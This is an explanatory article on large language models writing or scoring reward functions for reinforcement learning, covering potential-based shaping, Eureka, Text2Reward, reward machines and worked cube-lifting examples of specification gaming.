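# Large language models as reward designers for reinforcement learning, and the cost of querying them during training

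## What a reward function does and where a language model can help

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. A reward function calculates that reward from what the agent does. People usually write the function by hand, and it is hard to write one that produces the intended behaviour. Researchers have tried to automate this work for well over a decade, and since about 2023 many have used large language models. These are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text, and they can read a description of a task and respond with code or a judgement.

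### The loop

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares automated methods of reward design, gives the example of a simulated robot arm with the instruction "Lift the cube and hold it at the green marker". The arm succeeds if it holds the cube at the right height for two seconds. The simulator's state consists of the joint angles and the positions of the gripper and the cube. The agent observes the state and picks an action, here a set of motor commands. The simulator then advances by a fraction of a second and returns the new state and a reward. This cycle is one environment step. An episode is the full sequence of steps until the task ends or a time limit runs out, say after 500 steps.

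The rule that picks the actions is the policy, usually a neural network, and a recording of one run of it is a rollout. Training changes the network so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. What the training algorithm tries to raise is the return, the sum of the rewards over the episode:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives 100 steps from now adds about 0.37 to the return. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. The reward is the only part of this loop that specifies the task, so with a different reward, the same arm, simulator and algorithm could learn to throw the cube across the room.

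### Sparse and dense rewards

The most literal reward for the cube task is 1 when the arm completes a two-second hold and 0 at every other step. This is a sparse reward. It is hard to get without doing the task, but an untrained arm moves more or less at random and will almost never grasp a cube, raise it and keep it still for two seconds by luck, so nearly every episode returns 0. A run in which the gripper brushed the cube gets the same return as one in which the arm pointed at the ceiling, which leaves the training algorithm with no signal to learn from.

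A dense reward gives a signal at most steps. For the cube, it could be R = R_reach + R_lift + R_hold, where the terms reward bringing the gripper close to the cube, lifting the cube, and keeping it at the marker. The arm then receives some reward even for a clumsy first approach and can improve from there.

The arm may get more from the partial rewards than from finishing the job. Suppose the reach and lift terms each give up to 1 at every step, and a successful hold gives 100 and ends the episode. An arm that finishes at step 150 collects at most 2 × 150 + 100 = 400, while one that dangles the cube just below the marker until the 500 steps run out collects close to 1,000. Discounting at 0.99 narrows the gap, to about 178 against 199, but the dangling arm still collects more. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes more generally how bonuses that repeat at every step can favour long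 episodes and a late finish.

Reward hacking, or specification gaming, occurs when an agent earns high reward through behaviour the designer did not want. DeepMind (2020) blames the task specification, not the learning algorithm. That is right in the cube example, because the dangling arm maximised exactly the reward it was given.

### The reward design problem

A dense reward is a means to an end, so something other than the reward itself has to measure whether the end came about. For the arm, that could be the share of test episodes with a successful hold: eight out of ten gives 0.8. This is the benchmark score, which some papers call fitness. Write F for it, M for the environment, and A_M for the training procedure, which takes a reward function R and returns a policy. The reward design problem is then to find

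R* ∈ arg max E[F(A_M(R))]

over all the reward functions under consideration. In words: find the reward whose trained policy scores highest on average. The average is there because chance plays a part both in training and in testing. The formula also explains why the search is expensive. Nobody can work out F(A_M(R)) by reading R. Somebody has to train a policy first.

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) shows why one might not use F itself as the reward, using a simulated grid of 36 cells with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness goes up by one for each time step the agent is not hungry. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step after a drink. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and let agents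 learn under each function for 75,000 steps.

The reward that copied fitness, with a positive value for being fed and zero for everything else, did very poorly. The best reward gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry only, 1.0 for being fed but thirsty, and 0.5 for being neither. So it penalized thirst when the agent was hungry, although the fitness measure ignores thirst. Performance depended strongly on the size of this penalty and peaked when the rewards for the two hungry states differed by 0.04. Rewards that made quenching thirst too attractive produced agents that drank when they should have been eating.

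In a second experiment by Singh and colleagues, food sits in boxes, and in one version it appears only in the second half of the agent's life, so no agent can score before then. The best reward function rewarded agents for opening boxes even before the food appeared. Agents trained with it had already practised when the food arrived, while agents with a fitness-based reward had to start learning at that point. A good reward function thus gives a learner with limited time knowledge about the world that it would otherwise have to discover. This knowledge would help much less if the learner had unlimited time.

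The best reward therefore depends on the learner. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested this with 5,196 reward functions on a version of the food-and-water world. They ranked the functions by how well agents did under them, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8. The two rankings were almost uncorrelated (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order). One reward led to a cumulative score of roughly 5,000 to 20,000 at 0.99 and 87,000 to 102,000 at 0.8. A description such as "a good reward for lifting cubes" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the training algorithm and its settings.

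### Potential-based shaping

Shaping is extra reward that guides learning. It can change the optimal behaviour, though one form of it provably does not. In the standard example of the danger, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), shows the same problem with simple numbers. Each move has a reward of -1, reaching the goal has a reward of 100, and the designer adds 3 for each move in the right direction. A move forward then gains 2 and a move back loses 1, so each round trip gains 1. Without discounting, an agent that makes enough round trips collects more reward than it would get for reaching the goal.

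The cure is to take the 3 points back when the bicycle retreats. A round trip then costs 2, exactly what it cost before anyone added a bonus. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a theorem. Choose any function Φ, the potential, that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward r for a move from state s to state s′ by

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

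The rewards r and r′ then have the same optimal policies. Over an episode of T steps, the added terms cancel except at the two ends, leaving γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the task goes on forever, with γ below 1 and Φ bounded, the first term goes to zero. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and their order stays the same. In episodes that end, the first term remains unless the designer sets the potential of every terminal state to zero, a condition that *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states explicitly.

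For the arm, Φ could measure how close the gripper is to the cube and how high the cube is. Raising the cube earns a reward once, and dropping it loses the same amount, apart from the discount. Holding it just below the marker earns (γ − 1)Φ per step, which is slightly negative.

The theorem holds even if Φ is wrong. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, used a language model's estimate of progress as the potential and checked the result on a toy problem with three states. An adversarial potential, up to 20 times as large as the real rewards, lowered the value of the best policy from 0.90 to −5.05 but did not change which policy was best.

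The guarantee covers only which policies are optimal, not how soon training finds one, so a bad potential can still slow learning. This happens because, for several learning algorithms, potential-based shaping has the same effect as giving the learner an initial estimate of how good each state is (Wiewiora, 2011), and a poor estimate takes time to unlearn. Shaping also doesn't correct mistakes in r, so if the original reward favors the wrong behavior, the shaped reward will too.

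Most rewards written by people or language models do not have this form. A weighted sum of a bonus for closeness, a penalty for jerky motion and a bonus for the first grasp is generally not the difference of a potential between two states, even if the weights are sensible. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: for any added term without the potential form, there is some environment and some original reward for which the term makes the wrong policy optimal. Free-form rewards can still work well. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics came from direct shaping without the guarantee, and the experiments of Singh and colleagues suggest that useful rewards can look quite unlike the benchmark score. But a designer can tell whether a free-form reward was safe to maximise only from the behaviour of the trained policy.

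### From trial and error to automated search

In practice, people have written a reward, trained a policy, looked at the result and tried again. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites the survey as a reason to automate the work, and adds that 89% considered their own rewards sub-optimal. That figure is probably a share of answers rather than of respondents. The question was whether respondents had seen sub-optimal behaviour after training, and they could tick several answers. Of the 35 ticks, 31 (89%) reported a problem, but 4 of the 24 respondents ticked "no", so at most 83% of respondents can have said yes.

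The same researchers also watched 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, design rewards for the food-and-water world in one-hour sessions. Of these, 53% produced a reward that failed to encode the task in at least one layout of the grid. Most participants (83%) judged how good each state was on its own. One of them gave the highest value to being fed and not thirsty, a smaller positive value to being hungry but not thirsty, and negative values to the rest. The optimal policy under that reward is to stand at the water and drink forever. Only 30% mentioned rewards adding up over time, even though the algorithm maximises that total. The same mistake makes the arm dangle its cube, though the percentages come from a single toy domain and may not carry over to robotics.

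Attempts to automate the search for reward functions are older than language models. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010) evolved reward programs and kept those that improved learning, but searching freely over programs took a great many evaluations, each with its own training run. AutoRL (2019) tuned the parameters of reward components that people had already defined, so it could not add new ones.

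### Writing the reward or supplying its values

Unlike the older searches, a language model has been trained on a lot of code and text about the world, so its first proposal for the cube task will probably already include the distance between gripper and cube. There are two quite different ways to use this knowledge.

A language model can write the reward function, usually in Python, from a description of the task and the simulator's variables. The function then computes rewards during training without querying the model. The model may revise the code between training runs, as in Eureka, but the number of queries depends on how many versions it writes, not on how long each policy trains.

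The model can also supply the reward values during training. It takes a text description or an image of what the agent is doing and returns a score, or picks the better of two situations. Nobody has to express the goal in terms of the simulator's variables, which helps when no variable measures the thing that matters. However, the number of queries grows with the length of training. In the comparison of reward-design methods that supplied the cube example, training one policy takes a million environment steps on most benchmarks. A model that scored every step would have to produce a million scores, whereas reward code written in a single query covers all the steps.

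Potential-based shaping works with both approaches, since a model can write code for Φ or score the states itself, as in Hounwanou and colleagues' scheme. Some systems also have a model compare trained policies to choose among the rewards that produced them. These belong with the systems that write rewards, because no policy trains on the model's choices and the number of queries grows with the number of policies rather than the number of steps.

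## Turning an instruction into reward code in one pass

Systems in which a language model writes the reward in a single pass differ mainly in how much of the program they leave to the model. In some, the model chooses only a few numbers, while in others it writes free-form Python code based on the task description.

### From prompt to program

A typical prompt contains the task sentence, a description of the environment's variables and some formatting rules. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) includes the prompt used for a simulated robot arm. It starts with the arm's action space, seven numbers between −1 and 1, and lists the usual ingredients of a reward for handling objects, such as the distance from gripper to object and a penalty for large actions. The prompt then outlines the environment as Python classes. One line declares `cubeA` to be a rigid object, which has a position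 and a velocity, and another declares a function `check_grasp` that returns whether the gripper holds a given object. After the task sentence, the rules require GPT-4 to explain the task step by step and then write a function with a fixed name that returns a single number.

For the arm that has to lift a cube and hold it at a marker, the answer might look like this:

```python
import numpy as np

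W_REACH, W_LIFT, W_EFFORT = 1.0, 10.0, 0.1

def reward(env, action):
    gap = np.linalg.norm(env.gripper_pos - env.cube_pos)   # metres
    reach = np.exp(-10 * gap)                              # 1 at the cube
    lift = 0.0
    if env.cube_grasped:
        miss = abs(env.marker_height - env.cube_height)    # metres
        lift = max(0.0, env.marker_height - miss)          # largest at the marker
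    effort = np.sum(action ** 2)                           # squared motor commands
    return W_REACH * reach + W_LIFT * lift - W_EFFORT * effort
```

The simulator calls `reward` at each step with the current values of the variables and passes the result to the training algorithm. Suppose episodes always run for 500 steps, so the arm loses no reward by reaching the marker early.

Whether this reward works depends on its weights. Suppose the marker is 0.2 metres above the table, and the squared motor commands add up to 1 while the open gripper hovers around the cube and to 4 while it squeezes the cube and holds it at the marker. Hovering earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 per step, and holding the cube at the marker earns 1 + 10 × 0.2 − 0.4 = 2.6. If `W_LIFT` is changed to 1.0, which looks natural next to a `W_REACH` of 1.0, holding the cube earns only 1 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.8. Over a full episode, the arm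 then collects about 450 for hovering and 400 for doing the task. This weight is too small because `lift` is measured in metres and never exceeds 0.2, while `reach` runs from 0 to 1. Any `W_LIFT` below 1.5 makes hovering earn more than holding the cube, and the program still runs without an error.

### Preset terms and a planner

One way to avoid such mistakes is to give the model less to decide. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, wrote the reward terms themselves and had GPT-4 fill them in. Their reward has the form

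R(s, a) = −Σ wᵢ · nᵢ(rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ))

Each rᵢ is a residual, the difference between some quantity and its target ψᵢ. For the height h of a robot dog's torso, for example, the residual is h − ψ. The function nᵢ turns the residual into a penalty that is smallest when the residual is zero, and wᵢ is the penalty's weight.

GPT-4 writes the reward code in response to two prompts. For the first, it turns the user's instruction into a description of the motion by filling in a template with slots for torso height, heading, speed and the position of each foot. For the second, it translates the description into calls to a fixed set of functions, such as `set_torso_targets`. Yu and colleagues say the model sets both weights and targets, but according to their appendix, they chose the default weights themselves so that all terms had about the same magnitude. The model picks the targets and can switch a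 term off by setting its weight to zero, so it has little opportunity to make the hovering mistake.

A controller called MuJoCo MPC then uses the reward to choose actions, without any policy training. It plans a short sequence of actions in simulation, starts to carry it out, and plans again at the next control step. Because it can look ahead in the simulator, it works with simple rewards that might give a learning agent too little guidance.

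Yu and colleagues tested the system on 17 tasks, nine for the robot dog and eight for an arm with a dexterous hand. They generated 10 responses per task and ran each one 50 times. The system solved 90% of the tasks. Code-as-Policies, a baseline in which GPT-4 writes a plan using ready-made skills, solved 50%. The baseline's score depends on which skills it has, and the researchers gave it only three movement skills per robot. It did well on tasks close to those skills, such as touching an object, and failed on unfamiliar movements.

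The motion description also helped. Without it, GPT-4 often wrote a reward for an open drawer but left out the term for moving the hand to the handle. Users could also correct the robot as they watched, and it took four instructions to get the dog to stand up and moonwalk.

### Free-form code

Xie and colleagues let GPT-4 write the whole reward function, including if-statements and distance calculations over an object's surface. People who know the environment outline its classes once, and users then supply only a sentence per task. In the few-shot version, the prompt also contains a solved example, which the system picks from a library by comparing its instruction with the new one. If the code crashes, the system sends the error message back to GPT-4, repeating this until the code runs. These corrections reduced the error rate from about 10% to nearly zero. Most errors came from misusing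 the outline, for instance by referring to an attribute that belongs to another class or does not exist.

The researchers trained policies on 17 manipulation tasks from two robotics benchmarks, Meta-World and ManiSkill2. On 13 of them, the generated rewards matched or beat expert-written rewards in both success rate and learning speed. The comparison somewhat favoured the expert rewards, because the team had tuned the training settings to them. The researchers also tested six locomotion tasks without an expert reward, such as a backflip for a one-legged robot, and judged from videos that the policies succeeded in 94% to 100% of rollouts.

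In the few-shot setting, the library starts out with expert-written code for other tasks in the same benchmark. The generated program for Pick Cube gives 2.25 for success and 0.25 for a grasp, exactly the values in the experts' program for Lift Cube. The generated program for Lift Cube gives 5 and 1, just like the experts' program for Pick Cube. GPT-4 more likely copied the Pick Cube weights from the example than tuned them. Xie and colleagues instead take the unusual weights in Pick Cube, where the generated reward beat the expert one, as a sign that language models can tune weights. The zero-shot programs, written without an example, are better evidence of what the model can do alone. They usually added up all the terms, whereas the few-shot programs used if-statements to separate approaching, grasping and lifting.

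That separation matters on harder tasks. The team took the experts' own rewards and removed every if-statement, which left a plain sum of terms as in Yu and colleagues' design. On three short tasks the sums did about as well as the zero-shot code, but on three harder ones they failed. The result concerns policy training and does not contradict the good results of preset terms with a planner. (Eureka also used Language to Rewards as a baseline.)

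After a policy has trained, a user can watch a video of it, describe what went wrong and suggest a change, and GPT-4 rewrites the reward code. On Stack Cube, the arm put one cube on top of another but would not let go, probably because holding the cube in place earned about 3 per step, while letting go earned about 1 until the cube came to rest, when the reward rose to 5. The user wrote that the robot should release the cube, and the new code subtracted 3 if the arm was still gripping the cube once it was in place. After a second round of feedback, success had risen from zero to almost 100% for programs that started from a solved example. Programs that started without one improved less.

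Feedback can also clarify an ambiguous instruction. When told to make a four-legged robot lie down, GPT-4 wrote a reward that trained it to lie on its back, and one comment fixed this. In these tests, the researchers acted as the user and looked only at the videos and learning curves. Each round of comments required a new training run.

### Potential functions

The model can also write a potential Φ instead of a reward, and a few lines of code then add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the task's own sparse reward. If Φ combined `reach` and `lift` from the program above, a bad weight could no longer make hovering optimal. `effort` would have to stay out because it depends on the action as well as the state. The guarantee holds even if the potential changes during training, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* points out, so a model can keep improving the potential.

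*LLM-ALSO* (2026) restricts the language model further, to setting the weights of a potential whose components people define. In its test game, in which several agents must cooperate to collect food, these components include collection progress, approach and exploration. The restriction is meant to keep the search readable and leave less room for reward hacking. Later changes to the weights must outperform a control run without the change.

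*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the benefit of a potential Φ depends on the external reward and on the agent's initial estimates of each action's return. The shaping reward can even have the wrong sign. With γ = 0.99, a small step forward that raises Φ from 0.500 to 0.504 earns 0.99 × 0.504 − 0.500, or about −0.001, so the agent is penalized for making progress. Subtracting 1 from Φ everywhere changes this to about +0.009, but the same shift also gives the step back a reward of about +0.001.

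### Reward machines

In some tasks, the right reward depends on what happened earlier. Opening a door may deserve a reward only if the agent fetched the right key first, and this can't always be determined from the current state. A reward machine tracks such history with a small diagram of stages. It consists of a finite set U of machine states, a set P of propositions such as "the gripper holds the cube", a rule δᵤ that determines the next machine state from the current one and the propositions that are true, and a rule δᵣ that assigns a reward to each transition. A labelling function determines which propositions are true at each step. The policy takes both the machine state and the environment state as input.

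For the cube, the stages could be "empty", "holding", "at the marker" and "done". If moving from "empty" to "holding" adds 0.2 to the reward, dropping the cube has to subtract 0.2, for the same reason as in the bicycle example.

*ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to write the machine, the labelling functions in Python and a short instruction for each stage. The policy receives these instructions as numerical codes. A second model criticises the drafts, and a person can check the result. On three hard grid-world tasks with keys and doors, the trained agent got near-perfect reward, while none of the baselines made progress. In a Minecraft-like world, it learned to gather wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond, while an agent rewarded only for the diamond made almost no progress. The baselines had only the sparse reward, a curiosity bonus or a language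 model choosing the actions, so the results show that intermediate rewards help, but not that a machine is better than free-form code. When open models wrote machines for 1,000 tasks, the larger models made fewer mistakes, according to another language model that graded them.

A labelling function in Python still needs access to the simulator's variables. In *RM-VLM*, Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) replaced this function with a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, and used it to judge which propositions are true in an image. In a separate test of generating the reward machines, 114 of 120 runs produced a machine equivalent to an expert's, and the other six produced malformed ones. They trained policies with the experts' machines, so the experiments did not test the full process from instruction to trained policy.

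With those machines, a simulated robot put a cube in a drawer in 87% of trials, while policies trained on a vision-language model's judgement of the whole task succeeded in at most 6%. Wrong labels lowered success from 97% to 53% on a task that required closing and locking both a drawer and a window. Without a mechanism that tracks how likely each stage is, success was only 16%.

### Reward code from demonstrations

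Sometimes it is easier to show a task than to describe it. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, gave a language model a few recordings of experts and let it work out the reward. The model first marks the states in which the task looks finished, then writes several reward programs. Each program r gets the score

f(r) = mean of r over goal states − mean of r over other states

where r counts as 1 above a threshold and as 0 below it. The model then rewrites programs using the states they misclassified, and the better ones survive. This is no longer a single pass, but scoring a program takes no policy training. A policy trains only between searches, mainly to supply new states that the reward might get wrong.

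In BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, eight demonstrations per task were enough for a perfect score on recordings the search had not used. The table compares policies trained on the resulting reward code with policies trained on the true sparse reward, and with GAIL, an older method that trains a neural network to tell expert behaviour from the agent's.

| Task | True reward | GAIL, 2,000 demonstrations | Inferred code, 8 demonstrations |
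|---|---|---|---|
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Pick up an object at a described location | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Open the matching door (new task) | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| All tasks with one policy | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |

Sapora and colleagues invented the matching-door task in case the language model had seen the public tasks in its training data, and the inferred code fell furthest short of the true reward on this task. Recognising goal states is also not enough to train a policy. On the two-door task, an early program was correct but so badly shaped that the agent got stuck, and the model had to rewrite it so that the reward rose steadily towards the goal. If the model mistakes a failed attempt for a success, the reward will contain that error.

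### Where one-shot shaping helped and where it hurt

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* tests a single pass most directly. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, wrote each shaping-reward program in one call, and the researchers trained agents with ten random seeds. The success rates below include results for the researchers' own hand-written shaping.

| Task | No shaping | One-shot LLM reward | Hand-written shaping |
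|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 (key, door, goal) | 2.3% | 58.3% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor (find a hidden key) | 11.7% | 31.2% | 29.2% |
| Reacher (two-joint arm) | 65.0% | 77.0% | 75.4% |
| LavaGap (cross a gap in lava) | 64.4% | 64.3% | 63.6% |
| BlockedUnlockPickup (four subgoals) | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| FourRooms (find the goal) | 27.2% | 19.9% | 17.7% |
| DoorKey-5×5 (smaller grid) | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.9% |

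Shaping helped most when the task had clear subgoals and agents rarely reached the end by chance. FourRooms has no subgoals to reward, and extra bonuses seem to have disturbed exploration whether a person or a model wrote them. Agents already learned the small DoorKey grid without shaping, so a bad reward program could only make learning worse.

Results varied widely around these averages. On DoorKey-8×8 the standard deviation was 47 percentage points. When the researchers trained agents with five of the programs, using five seeds for each, the choice of program accounted for an estimated 96% of the variance, with an interval from 66% to 100%. Whether an agent learns the task can therefore depend on which program the model happens to write from the same prompt.

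Two kinds of error were most common among 49 revised programs. In 23, a repeated bonus outweighed the reward for completing the task. One of these programs gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time. In 17, the code misrepresented the environment, for example by mixing up the numbers that stand for actions. One-time bonuses are safer because they act roughly like potential-based shaping. Giving 0.2 the first time the agent picks up a key is similar to raising the potential by 0.2 at that point, apart from the discount.

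### What the code cannot see or check

Reward code can use only what the environment exposes as variables. A simulator provides an object's position, but a real robot has to estimate it. In real-robot tests, Yu and colleagues used an object detector and a printed marker on the table, and Xie and colleagues used an image-segmentation model with a depth camera. Extra information can also lower success. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, revised rewards for KeyCorridor reached 55% success when the model was given text descriptions of events and 87% without them. The descriptions included progress with irrelevant objects, and the model wrote rewards for that progress.

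Other goals have no obvious formula. Yu and colleagues give the example of "walk gracefully", which is hard even to describe in words, and suggest showing the system a video. Their preset terms also can't express a reward that changes over time, but free-form code and reward machines can.

The automatic checks in a single pass test only whether the program runs. The cube reward passes them whether `W_LIFT` is 10 or 1, and the program that taught an agent to walk in circles passes them too.

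## Improving reward code by training policies and revising

A bad weight in reward code, such as the `W_LIFT` of 1 that makes the arm hover instead of lifting the cube, has no visible effect until a policy trains on it. Eureka (Ma et al., 2023) therefore makes training part of the design process. GPT-4 writes a batch of reward programs, Eureka trains one policy on each, and GPT-4 then revises the program that produced the best policy.

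### The search loop

In outline, one run of Eureka works like this:

```python
best_reward, best_score = None, float("-inf")
context = instructions + task_sentence + environment_code
prompt = context

for iteration in range(5):
    rewards = [gpt4(prompt) for _ in range(16)]        # independent samples
    policies = [train(reward) for reward in rewards]   # one training run each
    scores = [benchmark_score(p) for p in policies]    # crashed programs drop out
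    i = scores.index(max(scores))
    prompt = context + rewards[i] + reflection(policies[i])
    if scores[i] > best_score:
        best_reward, best_score = rewards[i], scores[i]
```

The environment code comes straight from the simulator. A script extracts the part that computes the agent's observations and leaves out any existing reward function, so nobody has to write an outline of the environment, as Text2Reward requires. The instructions, which are the same for every task, specify a function that uses only variables the environment defines and returns the total reward and each of its components. The prompt contains no solved examples or preset reward terms.

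GPT-4 independently writes 16 programs from this prompt. If each program crashes with probability p, all 16 crash with probability p¹⁶, which is about 3% when p is 0.8 and 1 in 65,536 when p is 0.5. In every environment that Ma and colleagues tried, at least one program in the first batch ran, so Eureka can drop the faulty ones. Sampling 16 programs would not help if something in the prompt caused GPT-4 to make the same error every time, because p would then be close to 1.

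Sampling a batch of programs also helps when some run but train bad policies. If only one program in ten trains a good policy, a batch of 16 still contains at least one good program 81% of the time. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows how much programs written from the same prompt can differ. In one iteration of Eureka on a task in which a robot arm presses a button, all eight programs passed the automatic checks, but the best one produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time and the worst one produced a policy that never succeeded.

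Each reward program gets one training run with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and the program whose policy scores best on the benchmark is selected. With only one run each, a mediocre program can be selected by luck.

Eureka's next prompt contains the best reward program from the latest batch and a summary of how training with it went, but leaves out earlier attempts. Eureka stores the best program of the whole search separately, so if a weak batch passes a worse program to the next round, the best one is still saved.

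Each search generated 80 reward programs, 16 in each of five iterations. Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task because a search that starts from a poor idea may keep refining it. This meant training up to 400 policies per task, though each search took less than a day on a machine with eight GPUs.

### Reward reflection

GPT-4 could infer from a benchmark score alone that a reward had failed, but not why. Suppose the cube arm ends its training with a success rate of zero. If `reach` has climbed to nearly 1 while `lift` has stayed at 0, the arm gets to the cube and hovers there, so the reward for lifting is probably too small. If `reach` has stayed near 0, the arm never got to the cube, and changing `W_LIFT` would be pointless.

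Reward reflection is a text summary that helps GPT-4 tell such cases apart. Eureka records the value of each reward component at regular points during training, along with the benchmark score and episode length, and pastes these numbers into the next prompt. The prompt also includes rules of thumb. GPT-4 should rewrite the whole function if success stays near zero, and rescale, rewrite or discard any component that barely changes. If one component is much larger than the others, GPT-4 should bring it into a proper range. The numbers also show how well the training algorithm optimizes each component.

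In one published example, a simulated humanoid should run as fast as possible. GPT-4 wrote the reward exp(v) + exp(h), where v is the forward speed and h is the height of the torso. During training, the speed term rose from about 1 to 204, while the height term stayed at about 3.3. GPT-4 responded that the height term had little effect on learning. It then divided v by 5 and h by 10 inside the exponentials and added a penalty for energetic movements. The best score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

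At the speeds in that run, the new speed term would be about 3 instead of 200, so it would no longer dominate the reward. But the height term, which GPT-4 had identified as too flat, became even flatter. Since three things changed at once, it's hard to know which helped.

GPT-4's explanation of a change can also be wrong. In another example, a robotic hand has to turn an object to a target orientation. GPT-4 added what it described as a penalty for spinning the object too fast. Once the speed ω exceeds 5, the code subtracts exp(−10(ω − 5)). The penalty is 0.37 at a speed of 5.1 and practically nothing at 6, so it shrinks as the object spins faster. The score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43, but this could be chance because each program had only one training run. Eureka selects each program by its trained policy's score, so a wrong explanation does not count against it.

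### Results on 29 simulated tasks

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with ten types of robot, including four-legged and two-legged walkers, a quadcopter, an arm and several hands. Nine tasks came with the simulator Isaac Gym. The other 20, from the Dexterity benchmark, require two robotic hands to do things like pour from a kettle or take the cap off a pen. They compared Eureka's rewards with those written by the benchmarks' developers. GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorised the developers' rewards, because both benchmarks appeared around or after the end of its training data.

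The paper's abstract says that Eureka outperforms these experts on 83% of the tasks. According to the results section, it matched or beat them on all nine Isaac tasks and 15 of the 20 Dexterity tasks. This is 24 of 29, or 83%, so the figure includes ties.

The second headline number is an average normalised improvement of 52%. For each task, the normalised score is

(Eureka − Sparse) / |Human − Sparse|

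where each name stands for the benchmark score of policies trained with that reward, and "Sparse" means training directly on the benchmark score. A value of 1 equals the expert reward. The score measures gains relative to the experts' gain, so it can be large when the experts gained little. If sparse training succeeds 10% of the time, the expert reward 20% and Eureka 40%, the score is 3. With 10%, 80% and 90%, it is only 1.14.

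To limit the effect of outliers, the researchers clipped each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging. One program for opening a cabinet drawer scored 11.98, and without clipping, a single task with that score would have added another 31 percentage points to the average. The lower limit favours Eureka, since a reward that did worse than sparse training counts as 0 instead of a negative number.

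Language to Rewards, which uses preset terms, kept up with Eureka on simple tasks such as balancing a pole but fell far behind on tasks with many joints. It was already behind after Eureka's first batch, when both systems had sampled the same number of rewards. The researchers gave it an advantage by building its preset terms from parts of the expert rewards, but they weighted all terms equally, which may explain part of the gap.

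Three further experiments tested which parts of Eureka matter:

- Without reward reflection, GPT-4 saw only the benchmark score at several points in training. The average normalised score on the Isaac tasks fell by 28.6%, and it fell most on the tasks with many joints.
- A single batch of 32 programs did worse than two rounds of 16 on both benchmarks. Revision therefore added something that more first attempts did not, although the test covered only two of the five rounds.
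- With GPT-3.5 in place of GPT-4, scores dropped but still matched or exceeded the expert rewards on most Isaac tasks.

The best-known demonstration is a simulated five-fingered hand that spins a pen. This took a curriculum, a sequence of tasks that leads up to the final one. The policy first trained with a reward that Eureka found for turning the pen to random orientations. It then continued training with the same reward, but its targets were a fixed series of orientations that make up one spin. It learned to spin the pen for many cycles in a row. A policy trained only on the first stage could not complete a single cycle, and neither could one trained on the spin from scratch. The language model wrote the reward, while people chose the two stages and the series of targets.

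### Rewards that differ from the experts'

Ma and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4 had merely reworded familiar rewards. They computed Eureka's reward and the expert reward at every step of a training run and measured the correlation between the two. Most correlations were weak, and they were weaker on harder tasks. A few were negative even though Eureka's reward led to a much better policy. The researchers conclude that Eureka can discover principles of reward design that run counter to human intuition.

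The correlations rule out copying, but they are weaker evidence for new principles, because two rewards can be poorly correlated and still have the same optimal policies, as potential-based shaping shows. The correlation is also sensitive to extreme values. The drawer program, with a correlation of −0.30, gives up to 1 for approaching the handle, up to 1 for gripping it, and exp(20x) for pulling the drawer open by x metres. At 0.39 metres, which counts as success, the last term is about 2,400. Almost all the reward therefore comes from the drawer being open, and the arm gains little by staying at the handle without pulling.

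The other published example, with a correlation of −0.26 and a normalised score of 1.45, looks more like a mistake that happened to train well. It was written for the task in which a hand turns an object. The program measures how closely the object's orientation matches the target with a number d, which is 1 or −1 when they match and 0 when they are half a turn apart. The rotation reward is exp(−0.5 · min(d, 1 − d)). A perfect match therefore earns 1.65 if d is −1 but only 1.0 if d is 1, although the sign has no physical meaning. An object that is half a turn off also earns 1.0. The search kept this reward because the policy scored well.

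### How far "human-level" goes

The phrase "human-level reward design" in the paper's title means that Eureka's rewards did at least as well as those that came with two benchmarks. Some of the benchmark rewards were poor. The expert reward for pouring from the kettle led to a success rate of 11%, and one round of revision by GPT-4 raised this to 91%.

The search also had the advantage of choosing among up to 400 trained policies by their benchmark score, the same score used in the results. The researchers retrained the winning reward five times, which removes much of the luck from the final number. But the winner was still the reward that best suited this measure, and except in the test without reflection, the results come from the best of the five searches. The developers of the benchmarks had surely tried several versions too, though probably not hundreds. The expert reward for pushing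 blocks, for example, is full of disabled lines from earlier attempts.

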